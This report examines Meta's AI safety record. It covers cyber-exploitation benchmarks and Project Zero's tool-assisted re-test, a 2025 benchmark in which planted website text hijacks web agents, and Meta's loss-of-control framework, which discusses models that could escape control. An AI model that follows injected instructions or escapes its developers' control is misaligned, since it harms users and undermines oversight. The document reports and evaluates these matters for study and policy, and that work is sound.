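The choice of judge affects accuracy too. In MalwareBench, another of the 13 collections, GPT-4o agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 69%. Young and Moody recommend a panel of judges from different companies, partly because a model may be biased when judging answers from similarly trained models. In CyberSecEval's first version, two Meta models judged the answers, and most of the tested models were also Meta's. The reviewers have an interest here because they have published their own prompt collection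 and judging panel, but anyone can check Meta's papers to confirm that the statistic is missing.

### Project Zero's experiment

The exploitation tasks in version 2 avoid many of these problems. Each is a small program with a planted flaw, and the model has to supply an input that triggers it. The input either works or it doesn't, so scoring needs no judge. Meta generated most of the programs at random, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

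The models did badly, and most scored 0 on the buffer overflow tasks, in which an input too long for its reserved memory has to overwrite a neighbouring value. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown security flaws, showed how much these scores depended on the test conditions. Meta had given each model the program's source code and demanded a bare answer, with no room for reasoning and no chance to try an input and correct it. No human researcher works that way. Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime, in which a model can:

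- look up parts of the source code,
- run Python scripts to make calculations and construct precise inputs,
- run the program in a debugger, pause it and inspect its memory,
- report a solution, which the system then checks automatically.

A model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt, and the researchers let it make up to 20 separate attempts, so it could pursue different ideas. They first repeated Meta's test with Meta's own prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the tools. On the buffer overflow tasks, where 1.00 is a perfect score, they got these results:

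| Model | Meta's paper | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo went from almost complete failure to a perfect score without any change to the model. Extra attempts alone raised its score only to 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools and the chance to reason. The two smaller models benefited much less, partly because Meta didn't mention in its prompt that the task was to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

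The results for advanced memory corruption, where the model has to crash a program, are less clear-cut. The post's headline comparison is a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo's original score in the post's table is 0.16. A more sensitive crash detector doubled that to 0.32 with Meta's prompt and a single attempt. With 20 attempts, Meta's prompt scored 0.42 and Naptime scored 0.76. With one attempt, Naptime scored 0.36, barely more than Meta's prompt with the better detector. The researchers also found that some programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

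Glazunov and Brand thought language models still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. They pointed out that the tasks always contain a flaw and always take a simple input, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. They partly agreed with Meta about the state of the technology in 2024, but argued that Meta's test could not have supported that conclusion and that such a test might miss a breakthrough.

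### Low scores and low risk

A high score on an exploitation task proves that a model can do it, but a model that scores low may still succeed if an attacker changes the conditions of the test. This is particularly important for a company that gives away its models' weights, because it cannot withdraw them if someone later finds a better way to get a model to do the task.

Meta knew of the Naptime result when it published version 3 of CyberSecEval a month later. Wan and colleagues cited it as a reason to publish benchmarks openly, which is fair, since Project Zero could run its experiment only because Meta had released the tasks. But they still tested exploitation on toy programs and without extra tools, and listed both as limitations. Similarly, in the ransomware test they did not try further training or more elaborate ways of organising the model's work. Their finding that Llama 3 offered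 no dramatic help to attackers therefore applies only to Llama 3 with little assistance. Project Zero tested no Llama models, so its experiment does not show how much better Llama 3 would have done with more help.

### Current use, and harder tests

Young and Moody describe CyberSecEval as the longest-running suite of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. Researchers still use it for comparison, and *SeCodePLT* counts it among four representative benchmarks for secure code. Researchers evidently trust the suite enough to build on its tasks, though several don't take its scores at face value.

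CyberSecEval's tasks are now far too small to show what the strongest models can do in an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

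Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Version 2 of CyberSecEval did not allow models to do any of this. The ransomware test in version 3 is more similar, but it involved only one machine.

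Zero Energy has its own limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that no defenders were watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do with OpenAI's service. Testing without safeguards is much closer to ordinary use for a model with downloadable weights.

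## What became of the teams, programmes and open release that Meta described?

Meta wrote in October 2023 that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI Team. Twenty-two days later, on 18 November, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most of the staff went to the group that builds generative AI products and the rest to the AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta replied that it would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". It said the former members would keep supporting this work across the company, and that the new arrangement would help it expand that work.

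The team may have been weak well before that. Meta had formed it in 2019 to look for problems in how the company trained its AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* cites an earlier Business Insider report that layoffs in 2023 had left "a shell of a team", which had little control over its work and had to negotiate at length before it could carry out an initiative. If that is right, "continued to invest" was already a generous description when Meta published it.

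Safety staff inside a product group can change a product before it comes out, which a separate team often struggles to do, but they also answer to managers with a release date to meet. Meta kept building safety tools, launching Purple Llama 19 days after the news. However, Purple Llama deals with harmful content and cybersecurity, while the Responsible AI Team had worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

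### FAIR's research and its place in the company

FAIR, which Meta had credited with a decade of work on "safer AI systems", continued to publish research on risks.

AudioSeal, a watermarking method from 2024, helps software detect cloned voices. The researchers trained two networks together. One adds an inaudible signal to generated speech, and the other looks for that signal in each small slice of a recording, so it can find a few faked words in a genuine interview. The detector still worked well after ordinary audio edits and ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier ones. The researchers also attacked their own watermark and found that it is easier to remove when an attacker knows more about the detector, which is awkward for a company that argues for openness. The watermark also helps only if whoever generates the speech leaves it switched on.

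WASP, from 2025, tests whether prompt injection can hijack an AI agent that is using the web. The attacker can only post text on a site, as any user could. The agent has an innocent task on the same site, and the researchers record whether it starts to follow the planted instructions and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. Agents started to follow the instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", which is worrying because it disappears as agents improve.

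Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025 as advice to developers, assumes the same problem. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can see a private inbox should therefore need a person's approval to send messages. The rule limits what a successful attack can do but doesn't make a model better at recognising one.

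This research is useful and specific, more so than anything in the research section of the 2023 response. It is harder to tell how the amount Meta has done compares with other laboratories' output. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024, but it covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

FAIR lost influence within Meta. Yann LeCun founded the lab in 2013, and it never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Fortune (2025). In 2025 Meta declared superintelligence its goal. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, left in May. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2026).

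In August Wang divided the AI staff into four teams. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months, according to Capital Brief. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists FAIR as one of the four teams, all under Meta Superintelligence Labs. Another, TBD Lab, was to train the largest models. The Verge wrote that Meta seemed to have given FAIR a lower priority in the preceding months.

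The August changes involved no layoffs, but in October Meta decided to cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR. Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division* that the company was still hiring for the superintelligence team. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

FAIR survived as a name and a team, but within a year it lost its founder, its head and part of its staff. Other parts of Meta now make its safety announcements. Neither Meta's main statement on safety in April 2026 nor its release of a large open model that October mentions FAIR.

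### Open Loop, the academics and the Berkeley profile

The Berkeley standards profile has the clearest result of the three outside projects in the research section. Its first full version came out in November 2023, and a revised version followed in January 2025.

Open Loop's American programme was well timed, because NIST was preparing a generative AI companion to its risk framework. NIST published the companion in July 2024, about eight months after Meta and Accenture had started to study how companies used the original framework. It is hard to say how much NIST took from the exercise, since many companies and organisations were advising it.

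The Open Innovation AI Research Community was supposed to set its own agenda on the privacy, safety and security of language models. Meta still works with universities, but the partnerships it was publicising in late 2026 are about medicine rather than the risks of AI. In November it announced that it had expanded its academic partnerships and described researchers who use its funding and open models to train medical staff in poorly equipped hospitals, find the source of epilepsy in the brain and study rare diseases. This research is worthwhile, and openly released models clearly help with it.

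Meta's April 2026 statement on safety mentions neither the academic community nor Open Loop, the two programmes that took up most of Meta's 2023 answer. This suggests that they are no longer central to how the company presents its safety work, though it doesn't prove that either has ended.

### A test for what to release

In 2023 Meta wrote that some models are unsuitable for open release but did not say how it would identify them. It set out a test for this in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. By then Meta had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

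The framework starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent, in two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta works out threat scenarios and asks how much a model would contribute to them. The answer puts the model in one of three classes:

- Critical: the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario. Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts.
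- High: the model would help significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible. Meta does not release it and tries to reduce the risk.
- Moderate: the model would not help significantly. Meta may release it with suitable safeguards.

The UK government had asked for these risk levels under responsible capability scaling, and Meta had left them out of its answer. However, the word "uniquely" means that a model counts as critical only if it makes possible something that existing tools do not. As other companies' models become more dangerous, the same model from Meta would be less likely to meet that condition. The classification also depends on how hard the testers try, as Project Zero's experiment with CyberSecEval had shown.

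The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that the framework covered only misuse. The framework's scenarios all involve people using a model to do harm, and leave out the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes, which many safety researchers consider at least as serious.

In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with a new section on loss of control. Meta now also evaluates how a model behaves when it has more autonomy and whether the controls on it work as intended. It tests models before and after adding safeguards, and it promised a Safety & Preparedness Report for its most capable models, covering the results, the reasons for releasing the models and the remaining limitations.

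The first report was on a model called Muse Spark, which Meta concluded lacked the autonomous abilities it would need to pose a risk of loss of control. This only partly addresses the objection. The finding is reassuring about Muse Spark, but companies won't be able to make the same finding once models are strong enough to escape control. They will then have to show that a capable model has no tendency to cause trouble, or cannot do so, which is much harder.

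### Closed, then open again

Meta's practice changed more than once while the company was writing these rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This went little further than the 2023 proviso, but Meta did not release the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, when it launched in April 2026. Quartz (2026) called this a departure for a company that had built its AI identity on the open Llama models, and reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

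It did so within about six months. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop, under a licence that allows almost any use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggested that Meta had a commercial motive, since its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and openness would set the company apart.

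On 15 October Meta kept the promise by releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end desktop computers. Its licence restricts commercial use but lets many developers use it for free.

Three days earlier Meta had presented two new models, which *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes as the company's most capable to date. Their weights cannot have been public on 15 October, because otherwise Muse Spark Open would not have been the most capable open American model. So Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 just after it had a better model to sell. Whether or not Meta intended this, holding back the newest model for a while gives the company some time to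 see how people misuse the older one before releasing its weights.

Zuckerberg's reasons for openness have shifted too. In 2023 Meta argued that thousands of outside contributors would find and fix faults. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg instead made "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He distrusts the argument that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, since absolute power has rarely served people well. This is a serious argument, and a fault in one model doesn't refute it. But it works best for harms that other people can use AI to defend against, and is less convincing for a biological weapon, where the attacker may need to succeed only once.

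The release of Muse Spark Open also shows that some of Meta's protections depend on Meta controlling the model. In April, Meta had listed several protections for Muse Spark: filtered training data, safety training, product guardrails and automatic monitoring of live traffic. People who run the open version themselves can do so without the last two. Meta acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations" and gave this version additional safety training. It also pointed users to software for training the model further, which can weaken its safety training, deliberately or by accident.

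Meta assessed the model under another version of its rules, called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in a description accompanying the weights, but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". If outsiders then found a mistake in the report, it would be too late for Meta to withdraw the weights.

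### What the grades measure

Two groups have graded Meta on a broader basis than the Leverhulme Centre, which compared only written answers. One of them, Wang and colleagues, published a study of the White House commitments in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

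Meta scored 75% on the research commitment because it met three of four indicators. It got the point for safety research because it had built safety tools and evaluations for developers and regularly published research. It got the privacy point for a guide to privacy in generative AI and for expanding its privacy teams, and the child-protection point for partnerships with two child-protection organisations. It missed the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Wang and colleagues considered the teams behind Purple Llama and Llama Guard but did not accept them as evidence that Meta met this requirement.

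The score is a poor guide to the quality of Meta's research. Anthropic, which puts far more emphasis on safety research, scored only 50% on the same commitment because the study found nothing that counted towards privacy. A company gets the same point for one relevant paper as for a hundred. The break-up of the Responsible AI Team could not lower Meta's score, because the study did not deduct points for unfavourable evidence.

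The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses expert judgement instead. It gave Meta an F in its first index in December 2024, the lowest grade of six companies, and a D in both editions of 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Meta rose to a D+ and fourth place out of nine. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a questionnaire, which Meta filled in. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. These are the results for the four highest-ranked companies:

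| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

Meta did best on safety frameworks. The reviewers credited it with describing the risks it looks for in more detail, but the institute still recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows its own rules. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage employees from reporting problems.

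Meta got an F in existential safety, an area that includes technical safety research, the company's strategy for keeping very capable AI under control, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. The panel counted Meta's new rules on loss of control among several constructive attempts in the industry but judged them all "entirely inadequate". Five other companies also got an F, and none did better than a D+. An excellent paper on watermarks would probably not have changed Meta's grade, because the area concerns threats to humanity's survival. The F cannot be read as a grade for Meta's research alone, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute published only average grades for each area.

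The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. In February 2025 Meta had said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical level. When it introduced the new framework in April 2026, it said it would deploy models only if they met its standards, and did not mention stopping development. A company that restricts only deployment can keep developing a dangerous model and using it internally, where an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it or the model itself could cause harm.
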